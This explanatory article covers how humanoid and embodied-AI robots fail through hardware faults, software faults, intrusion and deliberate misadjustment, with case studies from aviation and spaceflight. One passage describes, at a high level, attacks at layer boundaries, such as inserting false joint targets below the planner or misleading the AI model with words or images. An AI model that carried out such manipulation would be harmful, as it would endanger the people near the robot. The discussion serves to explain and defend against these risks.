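# Risks of creative and humanoid AI robots: hardware and software failure, hacking, and deliberate misadjustment

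## What are creative and humanoid robots, and in what ways can they fail?

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body: a head with cameras, a torso, two arms with hands and, usually, two legs. A robot on two legs must balance actively to stay upright, so it can fall if it loses power. Makers choose the human shape so that the robot can use rooms, stairs and tools designed for people. For decades, most robots repeated movements programmed in advance. Many newer ones take instructions in ordinary language and use an AI model to choose their movements. Such a robot can become dangerous if a part breaks, its software is wrong, an outsider takes control of it, or someone with legitimate access changes its settings.

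A creative robot, as defined here, composes its own actions for situations its programmers did not script, usually using a generative AI model. "Creative" is a working description, not an established technical category, and researchers more often speak of "embodied AI". In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) use that term for AI systems that are grounded in the physical world and learn through perception and action. They concede that the label is partly a marketing technique.

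Engineers can know less in advance about how these robots will move than they could with older robots. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, explains that industrial safety standards assumed a robot with a known path. If engineers can map where the arm will travel, they can limit the risk with a cage or a laser tripwire. A robot asked to clean up a spill in the kitchen has no such path. Its model plans the route after receiving the request, based on what the cameras show of that particular room, so engineers cannot fence the route off beforehand.

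Robots can be humanoid or creative without being both. For example, a humanoid robot might replay a fixed dance on a stage, while a creative robot might have four legs or be a pair of arms on wheels.

### From an instruction to a movement

A robot's control stack is the set of programs that turn an instruction into movement. *Introducing Helix 02*, published by the American robot maker Figure in January 2026, describes a stack with three layers of software above the motors, each faster than the one over it. To see what each layer does, suppose someone at a kitchen table says "bring me the kettle".

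The planner, which Figure calls System 2, receives the words and the camera images. It turns the request into a sequence of goals: walk to the worktop, grasp the handle, carry the kettle to the table. It passes these goals on as "latents", sets of numbers that the next layer has learned to convert into movement. An engineer who inspects the data passing between the two layers therefore finds no readable command to check.

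System 1 is the layer of Helix that converts goals and images into movement. It receives data from cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips and measurements of the joints' state, and it outputs a target for every joint in the body, from the legs to the individual fingers. Figure calls Helix as a whole a vision-language-action model, which is a model that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements.

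The balance and joint controller, System 0, runs below it and is a neural network with 10 million parameters (numbers adjusted during training). When the robot holds a full kettle at arm's length, its weight shifts forward, and System 0 has to move the hips and ankles to keep it from tipping over. System 0 sends commands to the actuators, which are motors with gearing. Their drive electronics turn each command into electric current, which produces torque.

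Figure gives rates for System 1 and System 0 but not for the planner or the motor drives. Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, an entry in a catalogue of AI models, puts the previous generation's planner at about 7 to 9 updates a second. Figure's *Helix* introduced that generation in February 2025 to control only the upper body.

| Layer | What it puts out | Updates per second | Time between updates |
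|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (System 2) | Goals, as numbers | About 7–9 in the 2025 Helix; no published rate for Helix 02 | About 110–140 milliseconds |
| Vision-language-action model (System 1) | A target for each joint | 200 | 5 milliseconds |
| Balance and joint controller (System 0) | Commands to the actuators | 1,000 | 1 millisecond |
| Motor drives | Electric current | No published rate for Helix 02; commonly 10,000 or more in electric drives | Commonly 0.1 milliseconds or less |

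If the newer planner runs at the same rate as the older one, then for each plan update System 1 issues 22 to 29 sets of joint targets and System 0 issues 110 to 140 commands. A wrong value at these lower levels can therefore reach the motors many times before the planner processes another image.

The way Figure built System 0 also affects how engineers can find faults. The company replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code with a network trained entirely in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of human motion data. Engineers can check code by reading it line by line, but to check a network they depend much more on tests, which cover only the situations that someone thought to include.

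Figure's main demonstration is a four-minute run in which the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher, performing 61 actions without human help. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the company did not give an error rate or the number of attempts, and that the dishes were plastic. The run is evidence that the system can do the job, but it provides little information about how often it succeeds.

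### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who work on dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which people mix up in everyday speech. A fault is a defect or other cause of an error. An error is a wrong value or state inside the system. A failure occurs when the system does not behave as it should.

In the kettle errand, wear in the wrist's angle sensor is a fault. The worn sensor reads level when the wrist is tilted by ten degrees, and the false angle in the controller's memory is an error. The robot has failed when water spills from the spout.

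The designer can interrupt the chain at each step. A fault can lie dormant for months if the robot never turns its wrist far enough to trigger it. An error does no harm if another measurement, say from the palm camera, exposes it in time and the software acts on the discrepancy. Whether something is called a failure or a fault also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, so the sensor's failure is a fault in the arm that contains it.

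Four kinds of cause can start such a chain.

A random fault is a physical defect, such as a worn part or a flipped memory bit, that occurs in one robot at an unpredictable time and leaves identical robots unaffected. The wrist sensor fault is an example. Random faults can occur at every layer because every layer runs on hardware. A flipped bit in the planner's memory may corrupt the goal, while a cracked gear in the ankle can prevent the robot from carrying out a correct command from System 0.

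A systematic fault is a mistake in design or software that is present in every copy and appears whenever its triggering conditions occur. If the training data for the vision-language-action model contained few full kettles, every robot with that model might carry a full kettle as fast as an empty one and spill the water, and replacing the motors would not fix the problem. Barez uses a kettle to show why such mistakes are hard to rule out. The tilt, the flow and the path of the arm are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so checking the movement alone cannot distinguish the two. Perlo and colleagues also describe the "reality gap", the persistent difficulty of getting models trained in simulation to behave as intended in a real room.

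An intrusion is the work of an outsider who gains control of the robot or of the data that flow through it. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 89 studies and sorted 39 known attacks into seven layers of a humanoid:

- the physical parts;
- sensing and perception;
- data processing, which includes the real-time control loops;
- middleware, the software that carries messages between programs;
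- decision-making;
- applications;
- the interface with people.

They found that security problems cluster at the boundaries between layers, where one component accepts data from another. The kettle errand crosses the boundaries from the microphone to the planner, from the planner to System 1, and from System 1 to System 0. An intruder who can insert false joint targets between System 1 and System 0 does not need to touch the planner, so anyone who inspects the plan afterwards will find nothing wrong with it. An attacker may also mislead the AI model with words or images, without breaking into any computer.

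Deliberate misadjustment is a harmful change to a robot's settings, calibration, limits or rules, made on purpose by someone able to change them. A service technician might raise the arm's speed limit, or shift the wrist's calibration so that the robot tilts its hand when it should hold it level. The technician doesn't need to steal a password or change the program code. If the robot logs the change, the entry may look like ordinary maintenance.

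All four failures look the same to someone at the kitchen table, because hot water ends up in the wrong place each time, but they need different remedies. A random fault requires a new part, while a systematic fault must be corrected in every unit that shares the design. After an intrusion, the owner has to lock the intruder out and check whatever else was connected. After a misadjustment, someone has to find out who changed which settings.

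### Safety and security

Safety, in the engineering sense, is protection against accidents, while security is protection against adversaries. Random and systematic faults are therefore safety problems, and intrusion and deliberate misadjustment are security problems. Perlo and colleagues make nearly the same division when they sort the physical risks of embodied AI into accidental and purposeful harm.

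Wear and deliberate attack call for different kinds of evidence. A manufacturer can run a hundred wrist joints until they wear out and use the results to estimate how long the next one will last. No comparable test exists for an attacker, who can wait until a person is standing next to the robot and can try another route if the first is blocked. Years of accident-free operation are good evidence about wear but weak evidence about attack, because perhaps nobody has tried to attack the robot yet.

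Accidental failures and attacks can overlap, however. A programming mistake that would almost never cause an accident may give an intruder a way in, so a systematic fault and an intrusion often act together. In other cases, only intention distinguishes an accident from an attack. A technician might enter the wrong speed limit out of tiredness or in order to hurt someone. The robot is in the same state either way, so inspecting it will not always show which happened.

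### How many humanoids there are, and who steers them

The best available counts measure shipments or sales, not robots in use. The market research firm Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). In August, Counterpoint Research (2026) had forecast more than 50,000 for the whole year and described that as growth of 210%, which implies about 16,000 in 2025. Together, that is roughly 54,000 shipments between January 2025 and September 2026. Some of those robots will be in storage, under repair or already scrapped, and shipments since September add to the total, so the number in use can be estimated only roughly, at tens of thousands.

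Other counts of humanoid robot shipments differ, sometimes by a lot. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted more than 22,000. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000 from China alone. The committee's figure calls for the most caution because the other three are fairly close together.

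Differing definitions probably explain part of the spread. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's statistical body, counted only about 7,000 humanoid sales in 2025. *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (Reuters, 2026) explains that the IFR does not require a humanoid to have legs but excludes consumer and military models. On any of these counts, humanoids remain a small share of all robots. *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (Euronews, 2026) reports over five million industrial robots in factories.

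Koetsier and TechNode report counts showing that Chinese companies made 95 to 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Those counts don't show where the robots work. According to Counterpoint, entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data together accounted for more than 60% of shipments in that half-year. Service and guidance accounted for about 19%, manufacturing 13%, and warehousing and logistics 5%. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants.

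In the third quarter, robots moved closer to the public, with shops, amusement parks and public transport the main source of growth, according to Infox.ru (2026). The Chinese maker AGIBOT may have close to 1,000 robots in the Chimelong amusement parks by the end of the year, and robots from its competitor Galbot have moved from trial to regular operation in pharmacies. Factory workers can receive training and stay behind a marked line, but most visitors to an amusement park will have had no training.

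It is unknown how many of these robots are operated remotely. Counterpoint's published figures do not separate them from autonomous humanoids. According to Reuters, the IFR counts a robot as humanoid only if it operates autonomously, but the reported tally gives no number for remotely operated machines. Evidence on individual products is patchy. The best-documented case is NEO, a $20,000 home robot from 1X. According to The Robot Report, 1X promised that NEO would fetch items and open doors from the first day, and that owners could schedule a remote operator for chores it had not learned. DroneXL (2025) reported that when the Wall Street Journal tested NEO in October 2025, every task needed a remote operator. Humanoid.guide's *Robotics Summit Report Flags Humanoid Teleoperation Limits* relays press reports that a person standing to one side was still steering the robot at a robotics summit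 in Boston in May 2026. OODA Loop noted in 2026 that 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch.

Makers' videos do not establish whether their robots act autonomously. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a small survey from a little-known site, checked ten of these videos in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as showing a robot acting autonomously, and five had no label either way. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the large majority of industrial robots of all shapes still follow scripted or remotely operated routines.

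Remote operation puts a person back in control of the robot, at least for the scheduled hour. It also requires a live camera feed out of the home and a control channel into it, and that channel gives an intruder one more place to insert commands.

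## What happens when a humanoid's hardware fails?

A humanoid's joints work by feedback. A sensor measures the joint's angle, the controller compares that angle with the target, and the motor turns the joint to reduce the difference. Feedback lets the robot hold a full kettle steady or recover from a nudge. But it also means that a defective sensor can make the joint move wrongly, because the controller keeps reacting to the false measurement as if it were true.

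### How a defective part produces movement

Suppose the shoulder has to swing the arm sideways from 20 to 30 degrees, and the controller commands 2 newton-metres of torque (turning force) for every degree between the measured angle and the target. In a healthy joint, the torque starts at 20 newton-metres and falls to zero as the arm reaches 30 degrees. If the angle sensor sticks at 20 degrees, the controller keeps calculating a difference of 10 degrees and commanding 20 newton-metres, even when the arm is at 30, 50 or 70 degrees.

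Two other parts of a typical controller make this worse. The damping term opposes fast movement, but if it uses speed measurements from the same stuck sensor, the measured speed is zero and the term does nothing. The integral term raises the torque the longer a difference between the target and measured positions lasts, which normally helps the joint overcome friction or a heavy load. With a stuck sensor, the difference never shrinks, so the torque climbs until it reaches the limit of the motor or the software.

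Even without the integral term, the arm can move quickly. In a rough, illustrative calculation, a constant torque of 20 newton-metres acts on a hypothetical arm that weighs 4 kg and is 0.6 metres long, with its weight spread evenly. The arm swings through 48 degrees in 0.2 seconds, and by then the hand is moving at 5 metres per second. At 1,000 commands a second, the rate of Figure's System 0, the controller has issued 200 commands in that time, all based on the same false angle.

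Designers can catch a stuck sensor by comparing its reading with a second measurement, such as the number of turns the motor has made. They can also program an alarm for when torque is high but the sensor measures no movement, although a healthy arm pressing against a wall would also trigger it.

Similar sensor faults have affected robots already on the market. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 advisory to users of three Universal Robots arms. The advisory warned of "unexpected motion following an encoder error". An encoder is the sensor that measures a joint's angle. The paper lists injury to workers as a possible consequence but does not give the number of cases.

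A faulty motor or gearbox changes how a joint moves in response to a correct command. A damaged motor may deliver too little torque, so that a loaded knee sags. A broken gear tooth can let the joint slip and then catch with a jolt, while a seized gearbox locks it. An arm on a pedestal may only miss its target, but a walking robot has to compensate with the rest of its body. Its balance controller detects the tilt and commands a quick step or a swing of the arms, so a fault in the left knee can make the right hand move suddenly.

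*Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives wear in surgical robots as an example of mechanical failure. Malfunctions of the da Vinci system have forced some surgeons to switch to open surgery. Those surgeons were already at the patient's side and could finish the operation without the robot.

A battery's voltage drops when the motors draw a large current, and drops further if the battery is old, cold or nearly empty. The motors can therefore run short of power just when the robot needs a fast, strong step to recover from a push. Battery packs also contain a protection circuit that disconnects the cells if they overheat or the current gets too high. Disconnecting them reduces the risk of fire but cuts power to every joint at once.

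The communication bus is the shared wiring that carries commands to the joints and measurements back. If a connector works loose, the controller may keep using the last angle it received, which has the same effect as a stuck sensor. The designer also has to decide what a motor should do when commands stop arriving. A motor that keeps applying the last torque may push against a person, but a leg may give way if its motor switches off.

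Late messages can be as harmful as lost ones. Suppose a joint shakes back and forth ten times a second, so each full swing takes 100 milliseconds. If measurements reach the controller 50 milliseconds late, each correction comes half a swing late, when the joint is already moving the other way. The controller then pushes with the movement instead of against it, and the shaking grows. If the controller is set to respond too strongly, a much shorter delay can start this kind of shaking.

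A bit flip changes a zero in a computer's memory to a one, or a one to a zero, for example when a high-energy particle strikes the chip. The effect depends on which bit flips. If the software stores an angle of 20.00 degrees as the whole number 2,000, flipping the lowest bit changes the angle to 20.01 degrees, which makes no practical difference. Flipping the bit worth 16,384 changes it to 183.84 degrees, but the robot may only twitch, because the next measurement overwrites the false angle a millisecond later. A flipped bit in a torque limit, a calibration value or the AI model can last until someone restarts the robot.

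Engineers have known about bit flips for decades. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, the software engineer Dewi Daniels (2026) describes the usual protections in aircraft. Error-correcting memory repairs many flips, but it does not cover the processor's registers and cache, where the calculation takes place. When Daniels worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, the team therefore kept three copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted. If one copy changed, the software could detect the change and restore that copy from another.

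### The Airbus A320 action of 2025

The best-known recent case of a suspected bit flip also comes from aviation. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French air accident investigators, reports that the drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected the aircraft's path. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to preliminary findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board reproduced on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025).

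Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The vulnerable part was the elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), which controls movable surfaces on the tail and wings. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, which quotes the manufacturer's alert to airlines, the problem affected one type of ELAC running software version L104. Airlines had to go back to the previous version, L103+, before the next passenger flight.

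The FAA order *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) states that a malfunctioning ELAC could move the elevator so far that the forces exceed what the airframe can bear. The order applied to 2,007 aircraft on the US register, of which about 550 potentially needed the change. *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian solar-data centre SIDC, gives a worldwide figure of about 6,000 aircraft.

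Airbus has therefore confirmed that radiation could corrupt the computer's data. It is less certain that radiation caused the drop on 30 October. In its order, the FAA calls the ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. According to SIDC, Airbus tested various scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out every explanation except a bit flip. SIDC also says there was no solar particle storm that day, so a cosmic ray is a more likely cause than the Sun.

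Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus dispute that radiation caused the drop. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that they rely on the French notice, which says the drop probably occurred while control was switching between ELACs. They allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault during such switches. In May 2026, Daniels noted that the US investigation was still open.

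Daniels suspects that version L104 made the computer more vulnerable to particles by adding a function that the other computer channels did not cross-check, but acknowledges that this is a guess. The safety engineer Peter Ladkin (2025) had made a related suggestion in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, that the new version might act on a stored value that is easy to corrupt. If either explanation is right, a random fault in one aircraft exposed a systematic fault in every aircraft with that software.

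An older case, which SIDC also recounts, is a firmer example of how a false measurement can cause a violent movement, because its investigation is complete. In October 2008, one of the three sensor units on a Qantas Airbus A330 produced false spikes in the measured angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart made the flight computers command the nose down, as if the aircraft were about to stall. The sudden movement injured more than 100 passengers. Australian investigators blamed the combination of the sensor unit's failure and a limitation in the flight software, and considered a bit flip extremely unlikely.

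Neither case gives a failure rate for humanoids. A robot on the ground receives much less cosmic radiation than an aircraft at cruising altitude, so each gigabyte of its memory should have fewer bit flips. But its AI model may fill many gigabytes, which gives particles more memory to hit.

### Why cutting the power can make things worse

When a factory robot malfunctions, the usual remedy is to stop it and cut its power. The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The table shows what each category means and how it affects two kinds of robot.

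| Stop category | Definition | Robot arm behind a fence | Robot on two legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate removal of power from the motors | Brakes halt the arm, perhaps off its planned path | Usually falls |
| 1 | Controlled stop under power, then removal of power | Halts on its path, then stays put | Can sit or kneel first, if the necessary parts still work |
| 2 | Controlled stop, with power left on | Holds its position | Stays upright, but can still move |

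A Category 0 stop is crude but effective for an arm. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as possible, so the arm may leave its programmed path. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial control equipment, calls this an uncontrolled stop. The fence keeps people away while the arm comes to rest. The arm is then in a safe state, meaning staff can leave it as it is without endangering anyone, because its base holds it up and its motors have no power to move it.

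A two-legged robot has no such base, and it needs power to make the constant corrections that keep it upright. If the joints go limp, the legs fold. Brakes in every joint would hold the robot in position, but it would stay standing only if its centre of mass were above its feet. When a robot is walking, its centre of mass is often not above its feet, because walking involves tipping forward and catching the body with the next step.

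A category 1 stop could prevent a fall by letting the robot kneel before the power goes off. But kneeling requires working legs, joint sensors and a balance controller, and one of these may have failed. A category 2 stop keeps the robot standing but leaves the motors powered, so an arm with a stuck shoulder sensor could keep swinging.

Emergency stop buttons raise the same difficulty. In ABB's *Safety manual for robot*, the emergency stop input triggers a category 0 or category 1 stop, both of which end with the power off. A humanoid that follows this convention has to fall or lower itself to the ground. A safety standard for robots that balance actively is still in preparation.

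### How hard a falling robot hits the ground

Basic mechanics gives an estimate of the fall. Treat the robot as a stiff, uniform rod of length L and mass m that pivots at its feet. At an angle θ from upright, gravity exerts a torque of mg(L/2) sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The rod's moment of inertia about the feet, which measures its resistance to being turned, is mL²/3. Dividing the torque by the moment of inertia gives the angular acceleration:

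(3g/2L) sin θ

While the angle is small, sin θ is almost equal to θ, so the further the robot leans, the faster the lean increases. Once the fall is under way, the lean grows exponentially with a time constant of √(2L/3g), becoming about 2.7 times larger in each such interval.

The centre of the rod drops by L/2, which releases an energy of mgL/2. If all of this energy goes into rotation, conservation of energy gives the head a speed of √(3gL) when it reaches the ground. The mass affects the energy but cancels out of both the time constant and the speed.

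The table applies these formulas to a small humanoid and, for comparison, to one closer to adult size.

| | 1.3 m, 35 kg | 1.7 m, 60 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Time constant | 0.30 s | 0.34 s |
| Time to fall from a 5-degree lean, starting at rest | 1.1 s | 1.2 s |
| Speed of the head at the ground | 6.2 m/s | 7.1 m/s |
| Energy released | 220 J | 500 J |

The smaller robot releases 220 joules when it falls, as much energy as a 5 kg weight dropped from 4.5 metres. The larger robot takes slightly longer to fall but releases more than twice as much.

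Real falls differ from this model. A limp robot folds at the knees and hips, which usually makes the head land more slowly. Its weight is also unevenly spread. In the extreme case of a 1.3-metre robot with all its mass in the head, the time constant would rise to 0.36 seconds and the speed would drop to 5 metres per second, but the energy would double. The model also leaves out slipping feet, air resistance and any forward speed from walking. A person hit by the robot would absorb only part of the energy, and someone standing close by would be hit before it reached full speed. A child on the floor could be hit near the end of the fall, when the head is moving fastest.

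The choice of stop therefore depends on who is nearby and how the fault affects the robot. If an arm is striking someone, cutting the power may be right even though the robot then falls. If a wrist sensor fails while a toddler is beside the robot's feet, staying upright and freezing the arm would be better. An ordinary emergency stop button triggers the same response in both cases.

### Reported malfunctions and what is known of their causes

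Public accounts of humanoid malfunctions seldom identify the part that failed. In February 2025 a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree lurched towards spectators behind a barrier at a festival event in Tianjin, and its handler dragged it away. The organisers called this a "simple failure" and said that the robot had passed safety tests, but they did not name a part, program or command as the cause. The robot may have stumbled and taken a quick step to catch itself, which could look like a lunge on video. A software fault or a mistaken remote command could have looked the same.

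A video from spring 2025 showed a humanoid thrashing about on a test stand near workers. *Malfunctioning AI Robots Pose Immediate Safety and Future Employment Risks*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, attributes this to "improper tuning", but that is not the finding of an investigation. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated, and the OECD states that the monitor does not represent its official views.

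Poor tuning is still a plausible explanation, because a controller that responds too strongly can make a joint shake harder and harder. A test stand can add to the problem if the robot's feet do not press on the floor, since the balance controller may keep trying to correct a tilt that the legs cannot change. In that case, the incident could have happened without a broken part and would count as a software or settings fault.

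The most detailed claims come from a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that the company fired him for raising safety concerns.

Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint, which alleges that a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in the steel door. The complaint also describes impact tests in July 2025 in which, by Gruendel's calculations, the robot generated more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Gruendel also alleges that Figure began work on an emergency stop for the robots' workplace and then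 largely abandoned it. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the complaint, adds the claim that the company removed a safety feature for aesthetic reasons.

Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit the "falsehoods" in court. Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), a December profile of Figure's founder, still mentioned the lawsuit. Until a court tests the evidence, the punch and the force measurements remain one side's account. Neither Gizmodo nor DDG reports a technical cause for the punch, so even if it happened as described, a hardware fault, a software fault or a bad command could have caused it.

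Accident records are better for other kinds of robot. Hamrikova and colleagues summarise a study of 77 accidents reported to the US workplace safety agency between 2015 and 2022, of which 54 involved stationary robots and 23 mobile ones. Unexpected movement was a recurring hazard, for example during maintenance or adjustment. The study attributed the accidents mainly to weak or easily bypassed guards, failure to isolate the power during maintenance, sensors that could not detect individual limbs, inadequate warnings and untrained workers. Most of these causes concern safeguards and working practices, so the study is little help in estimating how often a worn gear or a faulty encoder injures someone.

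## Why does a second copy of the software not protect against its faults?

Engineers often add redundancy by fitting a second part that can do the same job if the first fails. This works very well against worn parts and flipped bits, but it does little against a mistake in the software, because a second copy of the program contains the same mistake.

### What a spare is worth

Suppose a humanoid has two balance computers, either of which can keep it upright alone. Each has a 0.001 probability of failing at random during a year. If the failures are independent, meaning that one does not change the probability of the other, the probability that both fail that year is 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001. Among a million such robots, about 1,000 would lose the first computer, and about one of those would also lose the second.

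Real units are seldom fully independent. The two computers may draw power from the same battery or rely on the same cooling fan, and a bad fall can break both. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when several supposedly separate units fail for one shared reason. They describe its importance with a number called beta (β), the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a cause which also disables the other unit. If p is the probability that one unit fails, the probability that both fail is approximately:

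βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers the shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that occur together by chance. With p at 0.001 and beta at 5%, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is 0.0000009. The total is about 51 times the figure for independent units.

The table gives the results for several values of beta. The last column assumes that a shared cause disables all three units.

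| Beta | Robots per million that lose both of two units | Robots per million that lose all three of three units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Beta is the share of failures that affect all the computers at once. If it is zero, adding a third computer makes total failure a thousand times rarer. If it is 5%, the third computer makes almost no difference, and the designer would do better to give each of the first two its own power supply.

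A software fault belongs in the bottom row. Two computers that run the same program from the same starting state with the same inputs will do the same calculation, so any inputs that trigger a fault in one will also trigger it in the other. Beta is then 1, and the second copy adds no protection. For a software fault, the figure of 0.001 instead describes how often the triggering situation arises.

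Duplication therefore changes which faults matter most. Suppose each computer has a 0.001 probability of failing because of its hardware and a 0.0001 probability of failing because of its software. Software then causes about one failure in eleven. If we add a second identical computer, and 5% of hardware failures affect both (a beta of 5%), the probability of losing both to hardware is about 0.00005, while the probability of losing both to software is still 0.0001. The robot is much safer overall, but software now causes about two thirds of its failures.

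### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the ignition sequence began. Investigators recovered both failed units and read their memories, so the cause is unusually well established. The account below follows the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The rocket had two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software. Each used gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure the rocket's orientation and movement. One supplied data to the main computer while the other ran as a standby. If the main computer detected that the active unit had failed, it would switch to the standby immediately.

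Engineers had taken the software almost unchanged from the previous rocket, Ariane 4. It included a function that aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when its results were meaningless. On early versions of Ariane, keeping the function running let the launch team restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

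The alignment function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it into a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. A larger number causes an exception, which means the processor cannot complete the instruction and the program must handle the error.

The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an exception and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected partly to limit the processor's workload, and partly because they reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of horizontal speed on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. The board found no evidence that anyone had used Ariane 5's flight path to check the unprotected variables.

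The rocket was lost in less than three seconds:

1. At 36.7 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence, about 30 seconds after lift-off, the value exceeded the limit in the standby unit, which shut down.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason. The main computer had no working unit to switch to.
3. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data.
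4. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight. At about 39 seconds, the force of the air tore it apart and set off its self-destruct system.

If the active unit had failed first, the main computer could have switched to the standby, but the switch would have gained only about a twentieth of a second. Ten standby units running the same software would not have saved the rocket either.

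The specification required each unit to stop its processor after any exception. This rule makes sense if an exception means that the processor is broken and a healthy spare is available. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced the rule to a culture "of only addressing random hardware failures", and concluded that it had switched off two healthy units. If the units had carried on with their best estimates, the overflow need not have affected the flight, because the alignment result was no longer needed. The board recommended that engineers treat software as faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

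Ground tests could have exposed the fault. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. In simulations of the whole rocket, engineers replaced the real units with software models. When investigators later ran the unit's software with the real flight path, it failed in the same way. A systematic fault is repeatable, so a single test can reveal it, but only with inputs that trigger it.

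A company that moves a balance controller from a small humanoid to a larger one, or from a laboratory to a shop, takes a similar risk. The old robot's record is evidence only about the situations it encountered, not about how the controller will handle a longer arm or a steeper ramp.

### The Boeing 787's generator controls

Four identical units can also fail at once. In a directive published in the Federal Register (2015), the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power and that the crew could then lose control of the aircraft. The 787 has four main generator control units, which manage the generators on the engines. Each contains a software counter that overflows after 248 days with the power on, and the unit then goes into a "failsafe" mode. If someone had switched on all four units at the same time, they would all enter this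 mode together and the aircraft would lose that power, even in flight.

The directive does not give the counter's size, but the period fits a common design, a 32-bit signed counter that increases a hundred times a second and reaches its limit after about 248.6 days.

Boeing found the problem in laboratory tests. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off and on again at least every 120 days, which reset the counters, and estimated that this would take one hour of labour per aircraft each time. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced this routine with a requirement to install new software.

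Identical copies fail together when they share a fault and something triggers it in all of them at about the same time. Designers can sometimes separate the triggers. Both of Ariane's units measured the same rocket, so they were bound to reach the limit almost together, but the 787's counters reach theirs together only if someone starts them together. Starting the four units a week apart would have spread their failures over several weeks, although the software fault would have remained.

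Software updates can cause many robots in a fleet to fail at nearly the same time. If a company installs a release on all its humanoids overnight and restarts them, their counters all start from zero within a few hours of each other. A similar overflow would then stop every robot that had stayed switched on since the update, again within a few hours.

### What identical copies catch, and what a vote misses

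Identical computers are still useful, because many faults affect only one of them. The table shows what happens when two computers running the same program compare their results.

| Fault | Effect on the two computers | Does comparison reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped memory bit | One result changes | Yes, if the change affects the output |
| Dead processor | One computer stops responding | Yes |
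| Messages that arrive in an unlucky order | Often only one computer goes wrong | Often |
| Stuck joint sensor that both computers read | Both use the same false angle | No |
| Mistake in the program or AI model | Both produce the same wrong result | No |

The third row is an exception, because a second copy can help with this kind of software fault. Suppose a program works correctly if a joint measurement arrives before a new command but miscalculates if the command arrives first. The programmer's mistake is systematic, but whether it causes an error depends on timing differences of a few microseconds. Two computers rarely have exactly the same timing, so one may miscalculate while the other continues normally. For such a fault, beta is between 0 and 1.

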